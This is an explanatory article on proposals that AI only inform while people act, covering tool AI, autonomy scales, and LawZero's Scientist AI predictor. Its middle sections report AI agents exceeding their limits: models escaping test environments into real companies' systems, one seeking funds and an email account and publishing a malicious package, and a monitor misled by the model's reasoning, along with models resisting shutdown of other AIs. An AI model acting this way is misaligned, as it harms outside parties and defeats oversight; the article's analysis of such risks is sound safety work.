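# AI That Informs While Humans Act: The Case for Human-Only Agency and the Objection That Advisers Have Power

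## What it means for AI to inform while people act

Several researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) propose that it supply knowledge, predictions and plans while people make every decision and carry out every action. They fear that a very capable system with goals of its own may pursue something its makers never wanted, and may resist correction. They argue that this danger shrinks if the system only informs. Critics reply that a system able to answer hard questions already shapes the world through the people who listen to it.

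Suppose a patient needs a new heart valve and wants the operation at a good hospital in another city. She asks an AI for help, and it lists four hospitals with their waiting times and results, the trains and flights to each, and the price of every combination. She calls two of the hospitals, picks one and buys a ticket. Suppose instead that she makes the same request to an AI with access to her medical file, calendar and payment card. It picks the hospital, sends the file, accepts an operating date, pays the deposit, books the flight and messages her the departure time. Both systems may have the same information about heart surgery, but when the AI only lists options, nothing happens until she acts.

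### The terms

The AI that books is an agent: a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, with little direction at each step. Computer scientists have never settled on one definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, includes anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Narrower ones require steady progress toward a goal over a long period, through behaviour that nobody specified in advance. A definition near the narrow end suits this dispute, because the broadest includes devices such as thermostats, which don't raise the concerns at issue.

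A non-agentic system gives out information and neither pursues goals nor acts on the world. Some designs meet only part of this definition. A tool AI works out and displays options, such as a list of hospitals or a map with several routes, and leaves the choice and the action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 for building AI in this form.

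An oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to questions. This definition doesn't cover what goes on inside the AI, so an oracle could have strong goals and merely lack means of pursuing them other than its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that earlier research on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability.

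A predictor outputs probabilities for statements about the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build one. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs 0.05. A predictor can forecast what agents will do without being an agent itself. To estimate whether a hospital will postpone a patient's operation when a more urgent case arrives, it has to model surgeons and administrators, who have goals, but its output is still a probability. Bengio and colleagues contrast such a predictor with a system that makes its predictions, honest or not, to influence what happens.

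A bare predictor is awkward to use, so engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that controls what to ask the model and what to do with its answers. A scaffold can also turn a system that informs into one that acts, without changing the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the code queries the model about what an agent would do to reach some goal, executes the answer, feeds the result back in and queries it again.

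Finally, an intermediary is anything that stands between people and the information or results they want, and so affects what they see and do. Search engines and family doctors are intermediaries. The AI that listed four hospitals was one too, since there were other hospitals that the patient never saw.

### Removing actions and removing goals

LawZero's researchers divide agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples: a weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

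Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has no preference if its training score depends only on how much probability it gave to the correct category, but it acquires a small one if engineers give one category double weight. A language model that has learned only the statistics of human text also has no goals as a predictor of that text, though a prompt that sets a goal, or training on human approval, easily gives it some. Intelligence, the remaining ingredient, covers learning, memory and reasoning.

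A thermostat has an affordance, since it can switch the boiler, and a crude goal, which is to keep the room at 20 degrees. It mainly lacks intelligence. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts itself when dust builds up, and calls it a low-grade agent. The paper says that AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, does not usually count as an agent, because it takes no action beyond predicting.

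A brilliant AI with strong goals of its own could be confined to a computer with no network and allowed only to print text. This restricts its affordances but not its intelligence or goals. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a system with no affordances cannot affect the world, which is true by definition but hard to arrange. Bengio and colleagues (2025) illustrate zero affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome and is conscious but cannot move. An AI that answers questions is never in that position. They acknowledge that even a system confined to a sealed computer keeps some affordances, because it interacts with its operators. The AI can try to win over any engineer who reads its text. Its goals remain intact, and anyone who reconnects the network immediately restores the affordances it lost.

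A system without goals needs no box to hold it back because, although it may have many affordances, it has no reason to use them in one direction rather than another. Its weakness is that people can supply a goal from outside, with the scaffold that repeatedly prompts the system and executes its answers. It therefore needs protection from its users, whereas a box has to withstand the system inside it. "Let AI only inform" can refer to either design, and evidence for one is of little use for the other, since a box depends on its walls and operators and a system without goals depends on what training put into the model.

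It is hard to know whether a model has goals of its own. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, a visible loop that prompts a model until the task is done, from implicit agency, meaning drives that nobody specified and that the model acquired by imitating human writing and training on rewards. Its main example is a December 2025 report by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted the company's processors to mining cryptocurrency. Cutting the connection would stop the mining but would not change whatever in the model had led to it. A single incident cannot establish that "drive" is the right word for that cause, and LawZero has a rival design to promote. Still, an engineer who deletes the loop has no grounds for assuming that this also removes the goal.

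It is also uncertain how much removing one ingredient improves safety. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues claimed that removing any one would be enough to prevent most kinds of loss of control. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues made the more modest claim that it would substantially reduce risk. LawZero's design cuts both affordances and goals in case one cut fails. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* welcomes the three-part description but objects that enough intelligence can lead to the other two ingredients.

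Chai and Railton treat inquiry as itself a form of agency, because animals became intelligent largely by acting and learning from the results, and so did the game-playing program AlphaZero. If they are right, a system that never acts gains safety but learns less. LawZero accepts at least part of this loss. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, its planned system averages over both instead of seeking an experiment to decide between them.

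### From tool to agent by degrees

Autonomy also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it separately from a system's efficacy, the complexity of its goals and the generality of its skills. They borrow the idea of a scale from the car industry, whose six levels of driving automation start with a driver who does everything. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user. They follow one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, through the levels while keeping the model and its tools the same. The medical trip example can be taken through the levels in the same way.

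| Level | The user's role | The medical trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the search and makes the bookings; the AI suggests search terms and summarises a hospital's page when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | The AI drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work; she can take over its share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI plans and books, and asks for her preferences on the way; she can pause it and request changes |
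| 4 | Approver | The AI does the work and stops for her consent, for instance before it pays |
| 5 | Observer | The AI does the work and she watches |

A rule that only people act permits level 1 at most, because at level 2 the AI completes part of the job itself. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can take a very able model and make it consult the user before each step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator, but runs all day without supervision, has little agency and much autonomy. This helps the proposal because it means no technical law pushes capable systems up the scale, though commercial pressure may.

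The disputed cases are low on the scale. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, would count some web search as agentic, even though it seems only to involve reading. Wang's passive oracle draws its answer to a query *q* from a fixed distribution *D<sub>q</sub>*, so the same query has the same distribution of answers on every call. An agentic oracle's answer also depends on a hidden internal state and on the state of an environment, such as a set of files or the web. An oracle counts as agentic if it pursues a goal autonomously or has access to an environment, even if that access is read-only. A fixed routine that retrieves documents and then composes an answer is still passive.

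Bengio and colleagues instead allow a search if it reduces error on the question at hand, if its results enter the predictor only as information, and if the predictor is not trained to steer the world through its searches. The scaffold may run the search under explicit criteria that people can audit. Their condition therefore requires the predictor to stay free of goals but allows other code to act. A reader can accept LawZero's design without accepting the stricter requirement that only humans act.

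For a similar reason, people disagree about whether running code counts as acting. A program that finds the cheapest route to the hospital only calculates when it runs in a sealed test environment, but with a network connection and a card number it can buy the ticket. This difference matters because of what Wang calls "goal loss". A wrong answer from a passive oracle can usually be fixed with one more query, whereas a wrong action can put the goal out of reach. A patient who is given the wrong date can ask again, but she may not get her place on the operating list back if the AI cancels it.

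When an AI drafts an email and a person sends it with one click, the person performs the last act, but the AI has chosen the wording, the recipient and when to send it. Payments already work much like this. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the company's agents can complete purchases, with a security check for each one. The user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves by face or fingerprint, as Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. A strict reader will say that the agent acted, since it made the purchase, while a lenient one will say that the human decided. The lenient reading is defensible only as long as people look at what they approve.

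### A proposal against the trend

The 2012 advice to build tools rather than agents concerned machines that did not yet exist, but in December 2026 agents are ordinary products. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September and advertised them for tasks including travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announces that by 2 December they were part of a cheaper subscription worldwide and on by default in the company's enterprise plan. One example it gives is an agent that notices a price cut on a television its owner has already bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Meta sells a competing agent, Muse, and Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) treats the cheaper tier as a way to compete with it.

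The trend is toward AI acting with less human approval. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, though some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms. A rule that AI may only inform would have to take away agents that people and firms already use, which is harder than not building them in the first place.

Supporters and critics of such a rule disagree over three questions. The first is whether a system that only informs has power of its own. The system chose the four hospitals, and one with hidden goals might have chosen them to serve those goals. The second is whether people stay free to ignore it. The patient could have thrown the list away, but she is ill, she is not a cardiologist, and the list is probably better than any she could have made herself. The third is whether a rule that limits AI to informing could last when AI that books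 the whole trip is already on sale and would save her an afternoon on the telephone.

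## The case for leaving all action to people

The patient who picks a hospital from the AI's list is using it much as drivers use Google Maps, which was Holden Karnofsky's example of the kind of AI people should build. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend a charity that hoped to create a vastly intelligent AI with benevolent goals. Even if a hundred of the world's ablest people had checked the argument that the AI's goals were safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this belief. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and there could be no trial run of an AI that powerful.

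Google Maps scores the possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it changes a setting and looks at another. Karnofsky put the difference between such a tool and an agent in the second of two steps:

- A tool (1) calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D, and (2) reports the calculation in readable form, with A, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well on P.
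- An agent (1) makes the same calculation and (2) executes A.

For the patient, P could be her chance of a good recovery at a price she can afford, D could be the hospitals' published results, and A could be booking the second hospital on the list. The tool and the agent find A by the same calculation, so on this account the tool is as intelligent as the agent. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always choose the tool version, because most software already keeps the steps separate. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each.

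Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no motive to deceive follows from the procedure. P measures how well an action would turn out if someone took it. Neither of the tool's steps instructs it to raise P in the real world, so it has nothing to gain from deceiving a user. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. The tool can still misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

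Some critics thought a tool would have to collect data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that it could work from the data it was given and recommend what to collect next, and that people could review these requests less closely once the process had proved reliable. Others said that programmers racing for power would choose agents, and the essayist Gwern later made a related case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky answered that programmers that reckless would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so security measures would be needed to stop them. This reply succeeds against the Singularity Institute, but it also means that the tool design protects people only if something keeps others from building agents.

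By 2016 he was less confident. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers, which is a problem for tools because their second step depends on a report that people can follow. He still saw potential in tools but thought there was a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. Unlike Google Maps, a large neural network has no first step that somebody wrote and can inspect, and an engineer can't simply replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to report.

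### Errors caught before they do harm

If a person must approve a plan before it is carried out, a bad plan wastes only the time it takes to reject it, provided that the person reads it, has time to think about it and can tell that it is bad. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers a military example, which it dates to 1980. Computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. The error did no lasting harm because the computers had only informed people and had not acted themselves.

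Those officers had a second set of instruments to check against. The patient can check a single figure, such as a waiting time, by telephoning the hospital. She can't check a forty-step treatment plan that draws on more medicine than she or her doctor knows, yet a very capable AI would be most useful for plans of that kind. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints the tool argument, made the point with a spoof program that computes the best way to bring about peace on earth and invites the user to press Enter. Two years later there is only sunshine and the sound of crickets, which suggests that the plan brought peace by eliminating people.

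Karnofsky's procedure contains a partial answer, because the tool must also report the likely intermediate effects of its plan. People could carry out the first stage, compare the result with the forecast and stop if it differs. This protects them from plans that go wrong early and visibly, but not from a plan that goes well for thirty-nine steps and fails at the fortieth.

### What approval of each step would have stopped

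In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, the physicist Max Tegmark described an agent that had worked at its task for four and a half days, and called the episode a "canary in the coal mine". The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it eventually found four incidents. In each one, a Claude model was instructed to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and it entered real organisations' systems.

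Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, with no human turn between actions. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model needed an email address to open an account there, and to get the address it first looked for money to pay for a phone number. A person who had to approve each step would have had several chances to object. Anthropic had already judged, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that a human participant having to go to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise. Under the strict rule, which also requires people to carry out each step, somebody would have had to open the account and publish the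 package personally.

Human approval would have helped less in the incident with Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model mistook the real company for part of the exercise. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the test, knew that the network was open. An approver would have had the same false belief and seen the expected name on the request, so they could easily have approved it. A human check adds safety when the human has information the system lacks or judges better from the same facts.

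Anthropic also tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Nobody ran this experiment on human approvers, who might be harder to persuade, but it suggests that they should look at a proposed action before reading the system's explanation. Approvers would also need stamina, since some of these runs contained well over a thousand mostly dull actions.

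A defender of agents can draw another lesson from the four incidents, which is that models need better containment. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. The models were running without their usual safeguards, on tasks that told them to attack something, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but by September it also blamed the models' recklessness and their bias toward reading evidence in whatever way let the task continue. In a simulation based on the incidents, with an automated tester trying to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Models are also sometimes given internet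 access deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had done this and Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

### No goals, no reason to seek power

Money, access and freedom from interruption help with almost any task, so a system that pursues even a harmless task has a reason to acquire them. Mythos 5 looked for funds, although Anthropic found no sign that it had any goal beyond the exercise it had been given. A system that doesn't pursue tasks, such as Google Maps, lacks this reason to seek power and would gain nothing by owning the roads.

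The argument also needs the premise that a system which only informs has no goals, and this premise is much weaker. Even before Karnofsky's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had objected that an AI needs goals just to decide how to think. Tegmark, who favours tools, similarly grants in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that a language model has to model the aims of the people who wrote a text to predict it well, and so in effect simulates goal-seeking behaviour.

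These objections make it doubtful that anyone can build a very capable system without goals, or recognise one, though they don't refute the claim that such a system has no reason to seek power. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) concedes that it may be hard to make an extremely general and capable intelligence that people can't easily turn autonomous. He suggests weakening its ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. The second remedy has a serious drawback, since such an oracle wouldn't tell the patient which hospital to go to.

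### Someone to answer for the outcome

When an AI agent books a patient for the wrong operation, nobody can fine, dismiss or imprison it. Aguirre concludes from this that the law must hold people and organisations responsible for the harm that AI does. If only people act, a person has always made the choice. But to be held responsible, that person must also have had a fair chance of knowing better. A hospital administrator who approves an AI's operating schedule without being able to assess it is easy to identify, but she may have understood less than anyone else involved about what went wrong.

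Aguirre himself expects courts to have trouble tracing fault, because AI systems are complex, nobody understands how they work inside, and many parties are involved in them. The Anthropic incidents fit this description. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the connection or read the logs sooner. Anthropic announced that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but that voluntary decision does not establish who was at fault.

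Aguirre's remedy is to make developers liable. For systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, he proposes strict liability, which holds a developer responsible for harm without proof of fault. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning that all the responsible parties are liable and have to divide the damages among themselves. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could avoid strict liability by making a case that their product is safe. Victims of an AI agent would then have somebody to sue, so accountability doesn't require a human to perform the last act. Supporters of human-only action can reply that compensation is worth little after a catastrophe, and Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing harm on that scale.

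### Skills and a say

The remaining argument is political. Tegmark writes in *The Hopium Wars* that all of humanity, not just a few technologists and investors, should have a say in its destiny. In his 2026 interview he attacked the race to replace people at work and eventually in the big decisions about the future. Aguirre fears that AI run by a handful of giant companies will absorb much of economic and social life. If people have to carry out every action, a company or government with a harmful plan still needs many of them to cooperate, and some will refuse. People who do the work also stay in practice, so they can take over when the system fails.

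However, people can carry out an action without exercising a skill. A driver who follows Google Maps makes every turn herself but may never learn the city. Mitchell and colleagues warn that helpful systems can lead to over-reliance, though they don't measure any loss of skill. Over-reliance could happen with a system that only gives advice. The right to refuse also gives people only limited say. The patient can reject all four hospitals, but she had no part in deciding which four she saw. Karnofsky's tool helps a little because it has to show other good options besides the one it ranks highest. Aguirre considers concentration of power a real concern even in a world with only tools.

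### Grading autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues work at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into the year after their paper came out. They grade systems by how much control the AI model has over how a program runs, whereas Feng and colleagues graded them by the role left to the user.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
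| Router | Which branch the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, with what inputs | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to go on | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writing new code and running it | Nothing |

They then examine how moving a system down this table affects fourteen values: accuracy, assistiveness, consistency, efficiency, equity, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, relevance, safety, security, sustainability, trust and truthfulness. Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level. For example, a language model states falsehoods whether or not it can act on them. Autonomy can magnify such a risk, as when an early mistake leads a multi-step agent to take many wrong steps. They find that autonomy brings benefits as well as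 risks for five of the values, including efficiency and equity, but mark only rising risk for the other nine, including safety, security and privacy.

These marks are based on reasoning. The researchers collected statements about agents from marketing material, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and worked out the consequences for each value. They did not run systems at different levels and count the harms. Their conclusion that risk grows with the control people give up is plausible, and the long unattended runs at Anthropic are consistent with it. But it does not show how fast the risk grows or at which level it stops being worth taking.

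They do not oppose all agents. Their ban covers systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. It is unclear whether the ban applies to an agent that writes and runs programs inside a locked test environment, which belongs in the bottom row of the table but stays within constraints that somebody set. They say that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, have a better balance of risk and benefit. An agent that booked the patient's whole trip through a fixed set of approved functions could meet their standard, but human-only action would forbid it. They say humans should also keep some control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, which some people want in order to fight hunger or climate change.

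### Most of the benefits without the danger

Tegmark and Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, use "tool AI" more broadly than Karnofsky. Tegmark uses it for AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals, including self-driving cars and today's military AI. Aguirre sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems that are strong in one of these, allow with great care those that are strong in two, and forbid those that combine all three at or above human level. Tegmark describes a similar scheme in a talk summarised in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, and gives AlphaFold and self-driving cars as examples of what to build.

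They claim that such tools can deliver nearly everything people want from AI. Their best evidence is AlphaFold, the protein program. Its makers won a Nobel Prize, and by Aguirre's figures it needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He argues that medicine already has brilliant researchers, who need better instruments rather than a million digital geniuses to replace them. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that language models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if no larger models followed. These are forecasts, and AlphaFold is one success in a field with plentiful data and a clear test of whether an answer is right. General systems can also produce knowledge without acting. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has pointed to a chatbot's original proof of a conjecture associated with the mathematician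 Paul Erdős, and mathematicians can check a proof before anyone relies on it.

Self-driving cars fit the human-only rule badly. Tegmark expects them to greatly reduce road deaths, but they can do so only if they steer and brake without asking permission for each turn. Tegmark and Aguirre argue that we can get most of AI's benefits without superintelligence, but some of those benefits still require AI that acts. A strict rule would have to ban driverless cars or make exceptions for narrow machines, and Aguirre notes that even driving requires extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough.

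Aguirre acknowledges that his own, looser proposal has drawbacks. Asked whether people can manage powerful tools, he answers "a clear...maybe". A capable and loyal tool could give a malicious person the equivalent of a hired team of weapons chemists. He also accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, and considers this a serious loss. But he argues that humanity could still build the stronger systems later, once it knows how to make them safe, and almost everyone would still be there to benefit, whereas it could not undo a disaster. This is a good argument if the risk of disaster is substantial and the wait is short. It is less attractive to people who are already ill, some of whom would die before the cures arrived.

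## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

Google Maps has no goals because programmers wrote out its steps, but nobody writes out the steps of a neural network. LawZero's Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to produce an AI without goals through training. The design goes back to the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) promoted it as a way to understand the world and monitor agents. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues added precise conditions and a theorem.

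They trace the unwanted goals of today's language models to imitation of human text and to training on rewards. In a podcast interview recorded in April 2026 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio cited experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He suspected imitation because he could not see how this would earn a reward.

He models a safer system on a climate simulation, which gives the same forecast whether or not the forecast leads a government to act foolishly.

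### Who made the claim, and whether it is true

Suppose the heart patient's surgeon wants to know whether a new drug, D, halves the risk of stroke after a valve replacement. The manufacturer claims in a press release that it does, a cardiologist claims on a blog that it doesn't, and researchers have published the patient counts from one trial. An ordinary language model learns to imitate all three texts, so its answer tends to resemble what people write about D.

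LawZero's pipeline first turns each source into a statement that is certainly true. For example, it rewrites "D halves strokes", which may be false, as "the manufacturer claimed in March 2025 that D halves strokes". Bengio and colleagues call this kind of statement a communication act, and it includes the author, place of publication and date. They keep a separate syntax for facts, such as direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems. The pipeline would record the trial's patient counts as a measurement, and the trial report's conclusion that D works as a communication act, like the press release. It treats doubtful material as a communication act by default.

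The factual syntax can also express hypotheses, such as "D halves strokes", whose truth nobody knows yet. The scaffold puts the surgeon's question in this form to get an answer about D itself rather than about what somebody would say of D. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the design needs some verified facts, mainly to teach the model this syntax. The model can then use it for subjects such as psychology and politics, where verified facts are scarce. He expects a small percentage of errors among the facts to make little difference.

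Nobody has published an algorithm for this first stage. Bengio and colleagues only list what it must achieve. The sorting will sometimes be hard. Bengio accepts that a scientific measurement can be noisy or even fraudulent, and suggests that measurements may need their own syntax.

### Putting a probability on the claim

The predictor, Q, takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability, Q(*y* | *x*). Its training target is the Bayesian posterior:

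*P<sub>n</sub>*(*y* | *x*) = *P<sub>0</sub>*(*y* | *x*, *D<sub>n</sub>*)

Here *P<sub>0</sub>* is the prior, the probabilities before any data, which favour short explanations over long ones. *D<sub>n</sub>* is the set of *n* records from the first stage. The posterior is the prior adjusted to fit every record, using the rules of probability. No computer could calculate it exactly on this scale, so Q approximates it.

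In an example with invented numbers, the prior probability that drug D works might be 0.20, because most new drugs fail. The probability that the manufacturer would issue its press release is 0.95 if D works and 0.60 if it doesn't. The release therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the probability that D works only to 0.28. A hundred websites that copy the release add almost nothing, since they would have copied it whether or not D worked. If the trial's patient counts are six times as likely when D works as when it doesn't, they raise the probability from 0.28 to 0.70.

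Q can produce this number in a single pass through the network, or more slowly with the help of another trained component, the explainer. The explainer proposes hidden causes, which are unobserved statements that might account for the records. Whenever a record reports a claim, the claim itself must be one of the proposed causes, so the system must assign a probability to whether D works when it processes the press release. The explainer might also propose that the trial stopped early, when the results happened to look good.

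Q then scores the proposals. Suppose it puts the probability that the trial stopped early at 0.4, and the probability that D works at 0.50 if the trial stopped early and 0.84 if it ran to the end. The answer is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.84, or 0.70. The system repeats this with other sets of causes and averages the results. The surgeon can read the causes as well as the number, and can call the trial's organisers to ask when it stopped. A list of causes that sounds plausible but doesn't support the answer should break the rules of probability somewhere, and training penalises such inconsistencies.

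### Releasing or withholding the answer

Before the surgeon sees the 0.70, the scaffold queries Q for the probability of a specified harm, H, if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The designers describe H in ordinary language, for example as many patients dying because doctors replaced a proven blood thinner with D. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If H has a probability of 0.0010 without the answer and 0.0012 with it, the increase is 0.18. The surgeon would get the answer if α were 0.5 but not if it were 0.1. Bengio thinks society should choose the threshold. The scaffold also deals with answers that would change what they predict.

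Other researchers who want AI to be safe by design have tried to define harm with a mathematical formula. Bengio thinks this is impossible wherever people are involved. His design instead describes H in words and relies on Q to spread its probability over the possible interpretations of that description. A vague description should then make the guardrail more cautious.

The comparison treats silence as the safe option. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding an answer is risky need separate analysis. Medicine has many such cases. If D works and the surgeon hears nothing, some of her patients may have avoidable strokes.

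### Training that ignores consequences

The pipeline would be of little use if training led Q to prefer some outcomes to others. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the model's answers after their release. This rule forbids several common methods and covers the loss (the score that training is meant to reduce), the updates to the network's weights, and the choice among saved versions of the model. It excludes effects that the developers predict or hope for, as well as those they observe.

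| Training method | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding answers that human raters prefer | No | The signal is the answer's effect on the rater |
| Rewarding success at a task in the world | No | The signal is the outcome |
| Updating the model on the accuracy of forecasts it has already released | No | The forecasts may have influenced what happened |
| Choosing between saved versions by their errors after release | No | This also selects for effects |
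| Predicting the next word of a fixed body of text | Yes | It ignores effects, but it teaches imitation, so LawZero replaces it |
| Learning to predict what an action or answer would cause | Yes | The loss depends on accuracy, whichever outcome is better |
| Starting a new run on a larger data set that includes later events | Yes | The events enter as ordinary records |

Bengio rules out rewarding the system for accurate forecasts because a system built to maximise its future accuracy could lie now to get more computing power later, or could make the world easier to predict by getting rid of the people in it. A system that only has to explain past data cannot improve its results in these ways, because no answer it gives can change the past.

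Bengio and colleagues also rule out using the results of deployment to select future predictors. A company would struggle to follow this rule, since it would normally withdraw a version its customers disliked and build on one they liked.

The rule also has a mathematical form. If two possible futures share the same past and the prior treats them as equally likely, swapping their labels everywhere gives a relabelled version of the predictor. Training must treat the two versions alike, so it cannot favour the one that brings about a particular future. In the paper's example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and the predictor's published forecast shifts the odds of each step. Left and right are mirror images, so any pull toward +5 must come with an equal pull toward −5, and the predictor cannot bring the marker to +5 from every starting point. It can still bring the marker to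 0, which is its own mirror image.

The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the researchers have not worked out. Real alternatives are seldom symmetrical. A future in which hospitals adopt D differs in thousands of ways from one in which they reject it, and the prior is unlikely to give the two exactly equal weight. The researchers also leave open how closely the mathematical rule matches the plain one, and concede that it is hard to verify from a model's behaviour.

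### The safety bound

Training starts from random weights and stops somewhere short of the exact posterior, so there is some chance that it stops at a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem bounds the chance of getting one at any step of training:

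Pr(Q is dangerous) ≤ *C<sub>bad</sub>* × *R<sub>shell</sub>*

To define the two factors, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, which measures distance from the posterior. *R<sub>shell</sub>* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random. *C<sub>bad</sub>* is the largest multiple by which training can increase that share within a band. If *R<sub>shell</sub>* were one in a billion and *C<sub>bad</sub>* were 1,000 (both numbers are invented), the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C<sub>bad</sub>* were a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

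The proof is short. It multiplies the chance that training ends in each band by the share of dangerous predictors in that band, then adds up the results to get the overall chance of a dangerous predictor. No share can exceed *C<sub>bad</sub>* × *R<sub>shell</sub>*, and the chances of the bands add up to 1, so the total can't exceed that product either. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if the product is small, and nobody can calculate either factor directly.

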